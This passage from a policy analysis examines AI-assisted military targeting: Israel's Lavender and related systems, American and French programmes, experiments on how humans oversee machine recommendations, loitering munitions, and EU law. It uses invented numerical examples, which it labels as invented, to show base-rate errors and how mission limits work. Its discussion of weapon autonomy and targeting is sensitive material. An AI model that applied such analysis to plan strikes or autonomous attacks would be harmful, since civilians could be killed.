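The Israeli military also used commercial AI models. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that its use of Microsoft and OpenAI models had risen to almost 200 times the level before the Hamas attack. The military used them to transcribe and translate intercepted speech, among other tasks, and could cross-check the results with its own targeting systems. An intelligence officer said the system had treated a list of about 1,000 students taking an exam as a list of militants. The list was attached to several people's profiles. The officer noticed the mistake, but an analyst who checked only a target's sex would have missed it.

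In March 2025 the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 was training a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations so analysts could ask it questions about people under surveillance. The next month the *New York Times* reported that Israel had used an audio tool to estimate the location of the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari from his calls. The air strike that killed him in October 2023 also killed more than 125 civilians, according to the monitoring group Airwars. The identification was apparently right, so the civilian deaths came from the decision to strike there and the choice of weapons.

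In August 2025, the *Guardian*, +972 and Local Call reported that a classified Israeli database from that May listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health authorities had by then counted some 53,000 deaths, so named fighters would make up 17% of the dead. The proportion of fighters among the dead was probably higher, because the military could not name everyone it killed. The military disputed the figures. The figures cover every kind of attack, so they do not measure Lavender's performance.

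Foreign companies supply part of the infrastructure. A colonel who commanded the Israeli military's computing centre disclosed in a July 2024 presentation that the army used Amazon's cloud and AI tools from Microsoft and Google, according to Dawn's *Israeli army utilises tech giants to store data*. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. In May Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. In September it disabled some of Unit 8200's services, which may have made surveillance harder but did not shut down the military's own targeting software.

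### Israeli software in the war with Iran

Israel and the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Israeli jets bombed the leadership complex in Tehran and killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Mossad and Unit 8200 had spent years learning to follow Iran's leaders, and that the attackers changed the timing when they learned from intelligence that a meeting had moved from the evening to the morning. A senior Israeli defence official told NPR (2026) that hacked traffic cameras had helped locate Khamenei. The *Financial Times* reported that Israel had combined such footage with billions of data points to build a bank of targets, which NPR could not confirm. Ynet's *The first AI war?* cites a +972 investigation, which reported that AI also helped analyse the leaders' phone networks.

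In this case, the software only had to help find Khamenei, whose identity was already known, whereas Lavender was used to infer whether an unknown man was a fighter.

American planners were astonished when their Israeli counterparts arrived with thousands of Iranian targets, each already matched to a munition, according to *The Economist* as relayed by Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet. A European general told the magazine that Israel had given its decision-support systems more autonomy to generate targets "than I would ever have been given". A list prepared in advance can leave more time for checking than one made under fire, but it goes out of date. A headquarters may have become a school or an empty building since an analyst last examined it.

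All Israel News' *AI boosted Israeli Air Force capabilities during Iran war* reports that Colonel Rotem Beshi, head of the military's data unit Matzpen, described a system called LOCHEM that helps set priorities and plan whole waves of strikes on Iran. As an example of the search for mobile launchers, Ynet's *The bots struck at dawn* describes a drone that flies for ten hours and films a hidden launcher for only one minute. A tired operator could easily miss it. Software that points out the launcher seems useful, and its findings seem fairly easy to check because the operator can look at the same footage.

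### American software in the same war

The United States used its own system, Palantir's Maven Smart System. Senior American officials said it identified priority targets and helped to choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, said his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in seconds. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* links this speed to the claim that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

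On the first day of the Iran war, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. The *New York Times* reported that an American investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding does not show whether software proposed the school as a target. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says it is unclear how, and how much, the American military used Maven in Iran.

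### France's data platform and image software

Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French think tank IFRI told Dawn that "every military power of any significance" invests heavily in military AI. France's best-known project for intelligence data is ARTEMIS.IA, which the defence procurement agency launched in 2017. The platform is meant to combine images, intercepted signals, reports and other data from separate systems so that analysts can search them together and apply AI to them. Athea, a joint venture of the French companies Atos and Thales, received the contract for full development in 2022. France wanted a domestic alternative to Palantir, whose software its internal security service had begun to use in 2016.

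ARTEMIS.IA is closer to the IDF's description of Lavender, as a tool for cross-referencing intelligence, than to the Israeli witnesses' description. But a platform that holds such data could also run a program that scores people, and outsiders might not find out. The French ministry has described the platform's purpose only in general terms and has published no account of a strike in which ARTEMIS.IA proposed the target.

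French military intelligence uses software to analyse images. Preligens, which the aerospace group Safran bought in 2024 and renamed Safran.AI, trains models to detect aircraft, ships and vehicles in satellite pictures. If an analyst watches forty airbases, the software can count the aircraft at each one, and the analyst can look only at the bases where the number has changed. In 2022 the French procurement agency awarded Preligens a seven-year framework contract worth up to €240 million.

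These programs mainly look for equipment, so their errors are easier to find and the legal question is simpler. An analyst can check the label against the picture, and a fighter jet is a military objective by its nature. But an analyst cannot tell from a photograph of a man whether he belongs to an armed group. France also has far fewer targets to find than Israel did in Gaza, so its officers have had less reason to automate the search for people.

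AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, works mostly on narrower tools, such as the DeMAIA camera aid, but its plans are more ambitious. The ministry has bought a classified supercomputer on which the agency can train models with secret data, and in January 2026 it announced a framework agreement that gives the armed forces access to models from the French company Mistral AI. A language model that summarises intelligence reports can influence a target list, even if nobody bought it for that purpose. The ministry has not published rules specifically for this, though the full legal review that the ethics committee recommended in 2025 would cover it.

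French officers serving on NATO staffs may also encounter Maven, an American software system. NATO acquired a version of it in 2025, as Chatham House notes, and France's national ethics opinions do not govern how NATO configures it.

France publishes little about its targeting even when a strike is disputed, as in the Malian village of Bounti, where French aircraft bombed a gathering on 3 January 2021. The French armed forces ministry said that it had watched the group by drone for more than an hour and that intelligence had identified its members as jihadists. UN investigators concluded that the gathering was a wedding celebration and that the strike killed 19 civilians and three suspected members of an armed group. France rejected their findings but did not release the drone footage, so outsiders could not check how its officers had identified the men or whether they had used software to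 do so.

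## What human approval of a machine's target achieves

When software proposes a target, France and Israel both rely on a person to catch its mistakes. This protects civilians only if the reviewer rejects wrong targets more often than right ones. Rejecting targets at random would shorten the list without making it more accurate. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on people who supervise AI systems, similarly defines oversight as effective if the overseers can detect wrong outputs and intervene to prevent harm.

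### What the reviewer needs

To save the pharmacist who bought a fighter's old phone, the officer needs time to open the file and some information that does not come from the phone, such as a drone video of the man opening his shop every morning. A longer list of the phone's calls would not help, because relying on it would repeat the software's mistake.

The officer also needs to know how the software tends to fail. An officer who knows only that it is usually right has no particular reason to look for signs that a phone has been sold, but will look for them after learning that the software often confuses a phone's old and new owners.

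Finally, the officer needs the authority to refuse a target and must be able to do so without being punished. An officer who rejects a real fighter may be blamed if the fighter later attacks, but when a pharmacist is killed in a war zone, the mistake may never be discovered. One Israeli officer recalled superiors shouting for more targets, which makes refusing even harder. Approving a target also feels safer when a machine has recommended it. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes this as "moral buffering", in which people share the blame with the system or with whoever authorised it.

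An officer who lacks one of these things cannot make up for it with more of another. Ten minutes, for example, are of little use to an officer who can see only the software's score.

### How long 37,000 names take

The officer known as B. described a review of 20 seconds per name. At that rate, reviewing Lavender's reported list of 37,000 names would take about 206 hours. Ten officers working eight-hour shifts would finish in less than three days.

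Reviewing the list at ten minutes a name would take about 6,170 hours. The same ten officers would need 77 days, and a hundred would need about eight. An Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation. Whether such a review is feasible depends on how many reviewers the army assigns and how soon commanders want the list.

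The 206 hours are an illustration, since nobody has shown that officers reviewed all 37,000 names this way. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing the *Washington Post*, they attribute the way the army used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. If they are right, the meaning of those levels matters even more.

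### What "90% accurate" can mean

The invented territory has 30,000 fighters among its one million adults, and we can suppose that the software correctly classifies 90% of fighters and 90% of civilians.

| | Adults | Flagged as fighters | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 30,000 | 27,000 | 3,000 |
| Civilians | 970,000 | 97,000 | 873,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 124,000 | 876,000 |

Of the 124,000 people flagged, 78% are civilians, although the software is wrong about only one civilian in ten.

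"10% of flagged people are wrong" is a different claim, because the 10% is a share of the list, not of the population. On a list of 124,000 names, it would mean 12,400 civilians instead of 97,000. To find the same 27,000 fighters with only 10% of the list wrong, the software could flag no more than 3,000 of the 970,000 civilians, so it would have to classify about 99.7% of civilians correctly.

The reported check of Lavender was of this second kind, since intelligence staff sampled the names it had selected. The table therefore does not show that 78% of Lavender's names were civilians. An officer who hears that a system is "90% accurate" needs to ask which figure this is, because if it is the first kind, most of the names on the list may still be wrong.

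In the same invented example, if half of the flagged civilians are women, B.'s quick check that a target was male removes 48,500 civilians from the list. That leaves 48,500 male civilians and 27,000 fighters, so 64% of the people still on the list are civilians.

If the reviewers consult a separate source that is also right about 90% of fighters and 90% of civilians, the share of civilians on the list falls to 29%. That is a large improvement, but the list still includes 9,700 civilians alongside 24,300 fighters, and the reviewers have wrongly rejected another 2,700 fighters. The improvement also depends on the source and the software making different mistakes. If both rely on phone records, both may well mistake the pharmacist for a fighter.

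### Experiments with aircraft

The opposite of automation bias is **algorithm aversion**, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Armed forces have shown both. According to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), two accidents with Patriot missiles killed three people in 2003, partly because established practice favoured the automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the output.

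In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including France but not Israel. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

They did so in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Trust seems to increase with a little familiarity and decrease with greater knowledge.

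Changing an answer doesn't necessarily show bias, since the advice may have been right. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice, more than a trained image analyst would have. The main results pool all nine countries, so they provide little evidence about the French and none about French officers.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice by looking at the aircraft. The cadets followed the advice and switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the survey group.

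Those percentages also include rounds in which the AI was right. When its advice was wrong, the estimated probability of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, in a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This probably overstates their distrust. The cadets' figure covers 516 rounds, roughly all the easier rounds in which they received AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

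Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. But the "tested" adviser was as likely to be wrong as the other one, so the cadets were responding to its description, not its performance. Officers who hear that a sample of the software's names was 90% correct are in much the same position. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones, so good software can make the problem worse.

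The results carry over to combat only in part. The cadets were volunteers who earned a small course bonus, and no one could die from their mistakes. They could also see the aircraft themselves, while a reviewer with only a name and a score has no such independent information. The 8.3% may therefore be optimistic for lists of people. Kahn and colleagues add that if standard procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation and not with the individual's bias. What the witnesses from Gaza described is closer to this organisational fault than to individual bias.

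### Experiments with decisions to shoot

Dobos and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to fire a simulated remote weapon at a person who approached friendly troops. Some clips carried labels like those that image-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the presence nor the accuracy of the labels had a statistically significant effect on whether the trainees decided correctly.

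The trainees seem to have relied on what they saw in the clips, which they sometimes misjudged. In one series, they made the right decision much less often when the person carried a camera instead of a rifle. The experiment therefore gives little support to either side, because wrong labels did not noticeably mislead the trainees and correct ones did not noticeably help them. But the researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong, and 81 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

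The study with the most relevant participants is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in which Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross built a close replica of a military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which the security specialist Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than software. More detailed information removed the difference, and the team found no automation bias.

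This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to machines, but weaker evidence that they catch a machine's mistakes. If participants approved, say, 90% of the strikes that people proposed and 80% of those that software proposed, they would show aversion to the software while still approving most of its targets. An explanation that makes reviewers more comfortable with a wrong recommendation does not help civilians either. The participants also had no superiors demanding more targets and had not already reviewed hundreds of names that day. Shereshevsky himself calls for caution, as this is a single study with clear limitations.

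*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise and when people kept some control over it. The survey measured the trust officers said they would have in AI for strategic decisions, so it cannot show how well they would review a target list when tired.

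### How software could spare civilians

Software can give a reviewer information that no analyst could gather in time. It could search a week of drone footage for children entering a building, or detect that two men with the same name live in different towns. The NZ Herald reported that Israel estimated how many civilians were in an area using phone signals and image recognition in drone footage. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that leaving technical detail to software could, in a perfect world, give people more time for larger choices such as compliance with international humanitarian law.

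The Israeli military made this argument for the Gospel early in the war, and critics replied that the system was at best unproven (OPB, *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, 2023).

To prove the claim, an army would have to compare staff reviews of similar targets with and without the software, then find out who the targets really were. It would need to count both the civilians whom reviewers wrongly approved as targets and the fighters they missed. Records from real operations would also help, especially the number of strikes officers cancelled because of something the software showed them, and the difference between predicted and actual civilian deaths.

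The army would also have to report total civilian deaths, not only the average per strike. Suppose software cuts that average from four to two but lets the army carry out 400 strikes instead of 100. Total civilian deaths would rise from 400 to 800, even though the army could truthfully report that the average strike kills fewer civilians.

### More targets than anyone can question

American experience shows that AI can make targeting much faster. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026) reports that an Army corps using the Maven system needed 20 people for targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. Far fewer people are therefore in a position to notice a mistake. Many of the 2,000 probably passed on information and did not judge targets, so the loss of scrutiny may be smaller than the drop in staff. Even so, CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human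 Judgment?* warns that judgement may become a formality when systems make recommendations faster than people can question them.

Shereshevsky sees a deeper problem that would remain even if every target were lawful and every reviewer careful. IHL permits attacks on military objectives but does not require them. Armies have always left many lawful targets alone, sometimes out of restraint and sometimes because they could not find or attack them all. He and the lawyer Yuval Shany argue that software removes much of this practical limit, so destruction can grow enormously even if every strike is lawful. A reviewer who approves targets one at a time would not notice this cumulative harm.

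One proposed remedy is a stricter proportionality rule for software-assisted strikes. The law could presume a strike unlawful if the civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky accepts that the defending side might respond by placing more of its fighters among civilians. He also presents the argument as theory, and leaves open whether an army fighting a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software.

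Software could improve each decision and still lead to more civilian deaths if commanders use the time it saves to approve more targets. A staff that halves its work on each target could instead check the same number twice as carefully. In Gaza, the strike rate and witnesses' accounts of pressure suggest that commanders approved more targets. The Israeli military has not published a comparison showing that the software reduced civilian deaths.

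### "Informed decisions" and "independent examinations"

France's conditions for human control of autonomous weapons require informed decisions and enough information about the target. If the same conditions applied to a target list, an officer could not approve a target after a 20-second look at its score, because the officer would know only what the software had supplied about it. The officer would also have to understand how the system behaves, including its typical errors.

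France is less clear about review time and pressure on officers. It sets no minimum time for a review. Its ethics committee defends a right to disagree, but that right does not protect an officer whose superior judges the staff by the number of targets they produce.

Israel's rule is more specific about independent information. Analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of each target. In the invented example, this check reduced the share of civilians from 78% to 29%. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) distinguishes collecting data from analysing it, and asks whether anyone vets the software's targets before they reach the team that handles the strike. The intelligence officer and the commander who decide after the analyst are likely to repeat any mistake the analyst made if they rely on the same file.

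Training also matters, and the American-led Political Declaration on military AI asks states to train personnel to reduce the risk of automation bias. Israel had not signed it by April 2024, according to Fortune (2024), but it could still train its analysts without signing.

Both governments could test their reviewers without revealing any targets. They could record how long each review takes and how many of the software's proposals reviewers reject. If a list of 1,000 names contains about 100 mistakes and the reviewer rejects none, the review is not working. An army could also add names it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers catch, as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons. The test would have to take place during ordinary work, when reviewers are tired and commanders want the list.

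## Drones, loitering munitions and gun sights that find or track targets

A loitering munition can spend hours in the air between launch and strike. By then, the information that justified the launch may be out of date. How much an operator can still change depends on the weapon's design and whether its radio link works.

### From launch to impact

The munition first navigates to the search area. Its sensor then detects something that stands out, such as a hot engine or a radar signal. A person or software classifies the object, for example as a rocket launcher rather than a lorry. The munition tracks the object as it moves, then engages it by diving and exploding. Because the warhead does not separate from the aircraft, each munition can strike only once. Until shortly before impact, an operator may still be able to abort the attack, or the munition may abort it under a preset rule such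 as a time limit.

People can do nearly all of this by remote control. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone watches live video through goggles and can steer by hand until impact. If the drone has terminal guidance, the pilot still chooses the vehicle by marking it, and software then tracks it and steers the final approach. If software also classifies targets, the operator's influence over which vehicle the drone hits ends at launch, unless the operator must approve the attack or can call it off. Classification therefore matters more for human control than navigation or tracking, although a maker may call a weapon "autonomous" for doing any of the three.

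### Why jamming moves functions on board

Jammers can block the satellite signals a drone uses to navigate and the radio link to its operator. In *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l’usage de l’intelligence artificielle*, the French senators Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026) describe parts of the Ukrainian front where jammers block both almost completely. They conclude that drones and robots there need more and more autonomy.

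Software can partly replace each signal. A drone can work out its position by recognising the ground below it. Terminal guidance can take over from the pilot in the final approach, when the link is especially likely to fail because the drone is flying low and may be close to enemy jammers. Software cannot as easily replace the pilot's judgement of what a vehicle is. The senators note that on-board AI needs computing power, energy and cooling, all of which are scarce on a small munition, and that its performance can change in conditions unlike those it was trained on.

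The French defence staff said it now takes only about six weeks for an innovation to spread or for the other side to find a countermeasure. An army that changed its target-recognition software at that pace would have little time for the legal reassessment French procedures require when a weapon's functions change significantly.

FMES (2026), a French strategic studies foundation, reports that Hezbollah has flown explosive FPV drones in southern Lebanon that are controlled through an optical fibre cable, so Israeli radio jamming has no effect on them. The pilot keeps control until impact, although the drone can fly only as far as its cable reaches. Jamming is therefore a strong reason to move functions on board, but an army can avoid it without letting software choose the target.

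### Who chooses what in Israeli weapons

The table is based mainly on manufacturers' documents and trade reports. Some settings in the second column are inferred from how the weapons work.

| Weapon | People choose | The machine chooses | Can people stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Search area, launch time, types of radar | Which radar to attack, and when | The maker advertises it as fire-and-forget |
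| Harop | Search area, whether to attack | Possible targets and the attack route | Yes, while the link works |
| SMASH rifle sight | The target and whether to shoot | The instant of the shot | Probably, by releasing the trigger |
| Iron Dome | Areas to protect and, in most accounts, whether to fire | Which rockets are dangerous and how to intercept them | Yes, if the operator must approve |
| Trophy | When to switch it on, protection and safety zones | Which threats to intercept, and when | Hardly, once a threat is in the air |

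Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) calls its radar-seeking munition **Harpy** a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" in the brochure *HARPY* (2025). On its product page, IAI adds that the crew can launch Harpy without knowing where the target is. The officer therefore decides that any matching radar in the area is an acceptable target. This is easier to justify for radars than for most objects because a military radar sends out a recognisable signal, but the signal does not show who is standing next to the radar.

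Harop uses a camera and can search for up to nine hours. Its possible targets include tanks, command posts and supply depots. A depot can look much like a civilian warehouse, so an operator's judgement matters more than when the target is a radar. According to IAI's *HAROP* (2025), an operator supervises the mission remotely and can abort it. The company also advertises immunity to satellite-navigation jamming, which helps the munition stay on course but does not show that the operator's link would survive jamming. The Mini Harpy combines the two designs by homing in on radars and also letting an operator guide it by camera, according to Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*.

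The **SMASH** sight, from the Israeli company Smart Shooter, fits on an ordinary rifle. Wasserbly (2023) reported for the defence publisher Janes that its software draws a box around a possible target and the soldier locks on with a switch. According to Smart Shooter's *SMASH AD* (2022), the soldier then pulls and holds the trigger while the system tracks the target and times the shot. A British soldier who demonstrated the sight told Janes that it releases the trigger only if an optimum shot is possible.

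The soldier makes the legal decision, and the computer delays the shot until it predicts a hit. Smart Shooter's *SMASH 3000* (2026) reports the company's own test, in which trainees and experienced soldiers both hit a moving target 100 metres away with 80% of their first rounds, far more than with an ordinary red-dot sight. The brochure does not give the number of shooters or shots. Smart Shooter also recommends the sight for shooting at someone who hides behind a hostage, and writes that the computer makes the "split-second decision" on when to fire. The hostage may move before the shot, so the soldier has to keep watching and be ready to release the trigger.

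Accounts of **Iron Dome** disagree about whether a person or the system makes the final decision to launch. Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated* describes software that compares more than 800 possible interceptions for each threat and then asks for permission to launch. The operator can choose another plan or override it. An operator named Elisha told Israel Today about having to decide "in a flash" which rockets to shoot down, and the outlet reported that a soldier always pushes the firing switch. According to Mosaic's *How Israel’s Breakthrough Missile-Defense System Came to Be* (2018), crews have less than fifteen seconds against short-range rockets, so the system itself chooses while five soldiers monitor it. Both accounts could be right if Iron Dome has manual and automatic settings, as the Patriot does, but this is a guess.

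The Trophy system protects tanks from rockets and missiles. Its radar detects and classifies an incoming threat, and its computer calculates the interception and alerts the crew. If the threat endangers the vehicle, the system launches a countermeasure. Leonardo DRS's *TROPHY Active Protection and Hostile Fire Detection System for Armored Vehicles* (2022) describes this sequence without any request for the crew's approval. Users can define safety zones for friendly troops, but a civilian passing the tank may be outside them. Leonardo DRS, an American company, claims an "extremely low false alarm rate" without giving a number. The Israeli manufacturer, Rafael, has since added AI to Trophy's detection and decision-making to counter attacks from above, according to Egozi's *AI Supercharges Rafael's TROPHY Active Protection System*.

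### French programmes

France is mainly trying to catch up in loitering munitions, which the senators still counted among the gaps in its arsenal in July 2026. The French term for them means "remotely operated munitions". In principle an operator chooses the target, while software in some models assists the final approach. Current projects include Damocles, from the arms maker KNDS and the drone maker Delair, and Chorus, from Turgis & Gaillard and the carmaker Renault.

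Senators Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026) want France to go further with autonomy. In *La guerre des drones*, the summary of their report, they argue that France should not rule out any field of research for defensive purposes, because drones may attack too fast or in numbers too large for people to respond. They describe the operator of a partially autonomous weapon as "on the loop", meaning that the operator sets the conditions in advance. This is much weaker control than the live supervision that Human Rights Watch meant by the phrase.

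They add that partially autonomous weapons already exist, since nobody can redirect a fire-and-forget missile after launch. But such a missile does not select its own target if the crew has already picked one.

**Pendragon** is the most ambitious French project. The army and AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, want to form a first robotic combat unit by 2027, combining flying drones with ground robots that coordinate among themselves. The senators quote the ministry's figure of about twenty platforms. The Ministère des Armées' *Déplacement de Catherine Vautrin, ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants* (2026) gives 75 as the eventual total, so the smaller number may describe the experimental stage. ANKASAM's *France to establish its first combat robot unit by summer 2027*, citing the magazine *Le Point*, gives 10 to 15 ground robots and about 60 drones, coordinated by a small group of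 soldiers. Some of the robots would carry machine guns or missiles.

The commander would set the unit's task, and software would work out how the machines carry it out. AMIAD told the senators that it wants "autonomous tactical reasoning" that the system reassesses in real time, and that the software would eventually propose tactics unknown to current doctrine. France's own proposed ban might cover the unit, depending on whether the software could also change the mission without human approval.

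By summer 2026 the project was in trials. Army Recognition's *French Army tests hydrogen-powered Hermione UGV* (2026) reports that the army began a new series with the hydrogen-powered Hermione ground robot at Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan on 14 January. For a ministerial visit on 19 June, the ministry planned to show automated identification, automated firing and the pursuit of a drone inside AMIAD's test cage. A cage makes firing tests safe, but success there is poor evidence of how the system would perform among civilian traffic. The army was more confident and called Pendragon "the next move" after what is happening in Ukraine, Boursorama's *Programme Pendragon* (2026) reported in July. Funding for the experiments is secure, but the senators found that funding for a larger deployment after 2027 was still undecided.

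France's other ground robots mostly do unarmed tasks. During the DOUMENC exercise in November 2026, the army tested a robot that carries equipment, helps with maintenance and reduces soldiers' exposure to danger (Boero, 2026, *L'armée de Terre teste un génial robot terrestre conçu en un an*). Such a robot can injure someone by mistake, but it does not choose targets. That could change with DROIDE, a framework agreement with KNDS and Safran for a robot to support soldiers fighting on foot around 2030.

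The nearest French counterpart to the Israeli automatic defences is PROTEUS, a truck-mounted 20 mm anti-drone gun. In July the army was expecting a second version with AI that improves detection and tracking. The software is meant to follow several drones at once and help the operators aim and fire, not to replace them.

**Combat drones** that fly with the Rafale fighter are further from entering service. Dassault, the Rafale's maker, is working on a companion drone for the aircraft's future F5 standard. Such drones would need a high degree of autonomy to operate in heavily defended airspace. A lack of money has delayed the planned stealth combat drone, and the senators urged France to start its first work on collaborative combat aircraft immediately. After the break-up of the joint European fighter project, Großwald's *Dassault's Trappier Floats a Super-Rafale Fallback and Confirms an Airbus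 Eurodrone Rupture* (2026) described the Rafale F5 as a hedge in case a new French-led fighter is late. A Rafale pilot could approve a drone's shots one at a time or, with much less control, give it permission to attack a type of target.

### Searching 20 square kilometres for 30 minutes

Suppose an officer sends ten loitering munitions to search 20 square kilometres for lorry-mounted rocket launchers for 30 minutes. They fly in a line, and whenever the leader dives on an object that matches the target description, the next one takes its place. If they fly at 100 kilometres an hour and the leader's camera covers a strip 400 metres wide, it can scan the whole area once in that time.

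The area contains three launchers and 40 ordinary lorries. The software recognises 90% of launchers but also mistakes 5% of lorries for launchers. On average, the munitions would strike 2.7 launchers and two lorries. All these figures are invented, but they make it possible to compare the limits an officer could set:

| Mission | Launchers struck | Lorries struck |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 2.7 | 2.0 |
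| Stricter target profile | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Area without the main road | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Two hours instead of 30 minutes | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| At most two strikes | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Operator with an abort link | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| Link down half the time, munitions attack anyway | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Link down half the time, munitions hold fire | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The stricter target type requires a visible raised launch tube. With it, the software mistakes only 1% of lorries for launchers, but it recognises only 70% of launchers, so more of them survive.

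A smaller area helps most if the officer knows where the civilians are. In the example, excluding the main road would remove 24 of the 40 lorries and none of the launchers. Halving the area at random would tend to remove the same proportion of launchers and lorries, which would reduce the number of wrong strikes but not the share of strikes that are wrong.

The **duration** matters because traffic keeps arriving. If 15 more lorries drive in every half hour, the software assesses 85 lorries in a two-hour search instead of 40. This assumes that the software never reclassifies a vehicle it has already assessed.

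Limiting the number of engagements does not improve accuracy. About 43% of the strikes still hit lorries, but there are fewer strikes, and people can check the results before sending more munitions.

With the **abort link**, the operator in the example stops four out of five wrong attacks and none of the right ones. The link is also the only one of these limits that can stop an attack when a bus pulls up beside a real launcher, unless the munition can recognise the bus. Software that only looks for launchers would classify that strike as a success.

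When the radio link fails, the operator can no longer abort the strike or pass on new information. The munition's clock and target profile still work, but the limits on the number of strikes and the search area may not. A shared maximum of two strikes fails if the munitions cannot exchange data on what they have hit, so it is safer to launch only two munitions. The area limit depends on navigation, and a munition that has lost its satellite signal and has no good substitute may search the wrong area. Physical limits, such as fewer munitions or less fuel, are therefore harder to jam than limits that depend on a signal.

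Somebody also has to decide before launch whether the munitions attack or hold fire when they have no link. If they attack, they strike six times as many lorries as they would if they held fire, but holding fire spares half the launchers they would have destroyed and shows the enemy that jamming is a good defence. A commander who bought autonomous munitions because of jamming will be tempted to let them attack.

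### Evidence that a weapon attacked on its own

Wreckage can reveal a munition's sensors and sometimes its computer, but it rarely shows whether a person approved the strike. Investigators would need the mission log, settings and software version to determine that. Without them, a report of an autonomous attack may be evidence only that a weapon capable of one was present, as with the Kargu-2 in Libya.

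In April 2026 President Zelensky announced that Ukraine had won an engagement using only drones and robotic systems. His claim implies that no soldiers fought on the spot, but operators could have controlled the machines from a distance, so it does not establish that software chose the targets. The 25,000 ground robots that Ukraine planned to acquire in the first half of 2026 were remotely operated, according to Le Gleut and colleagues.

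Makers have commercial reasons to advertise both autonomy and human control. IAI calls Harpy fully autonomous and stresses the operator's role in Harop. It claims "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat" for both but publishes no strike or error figures. Harpy's claimed autonomy is believable, since homing in on a radar signal is much simpler than recognising a vehicle and IAI has sold the weapon as autonomous for years. Harop's abort function is also plausible, but a buyer would want to see it work under heavy jamming.

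There is better evidence that Trophy has fired automatically in combat than there is for any of the loitering munitions. The Israeli army has deployed Trophy since August 2009, and a rocket fired from close range leaves the crew no time to approve an interception. But Trophy fires at incoming projectiles, so its record cannot show whether a weapon can distinguish a launcher from a lorry.

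## European Union rules and the trade in Israeli weapons

The European Union's law on artificial intelligence does not limit how much autonomy the French military can give its loitering munitions. The EU leaves the use of weapons to its member states. It has more control over what its own defence funds pay for, and its restrictions on that funding affect Israeli companies as well as European ones.

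### The military exclusion in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Article 2(3) exempts systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). The exemption applies to any type of organisation, so it covers both an army and a private company that builds targeting software for it.

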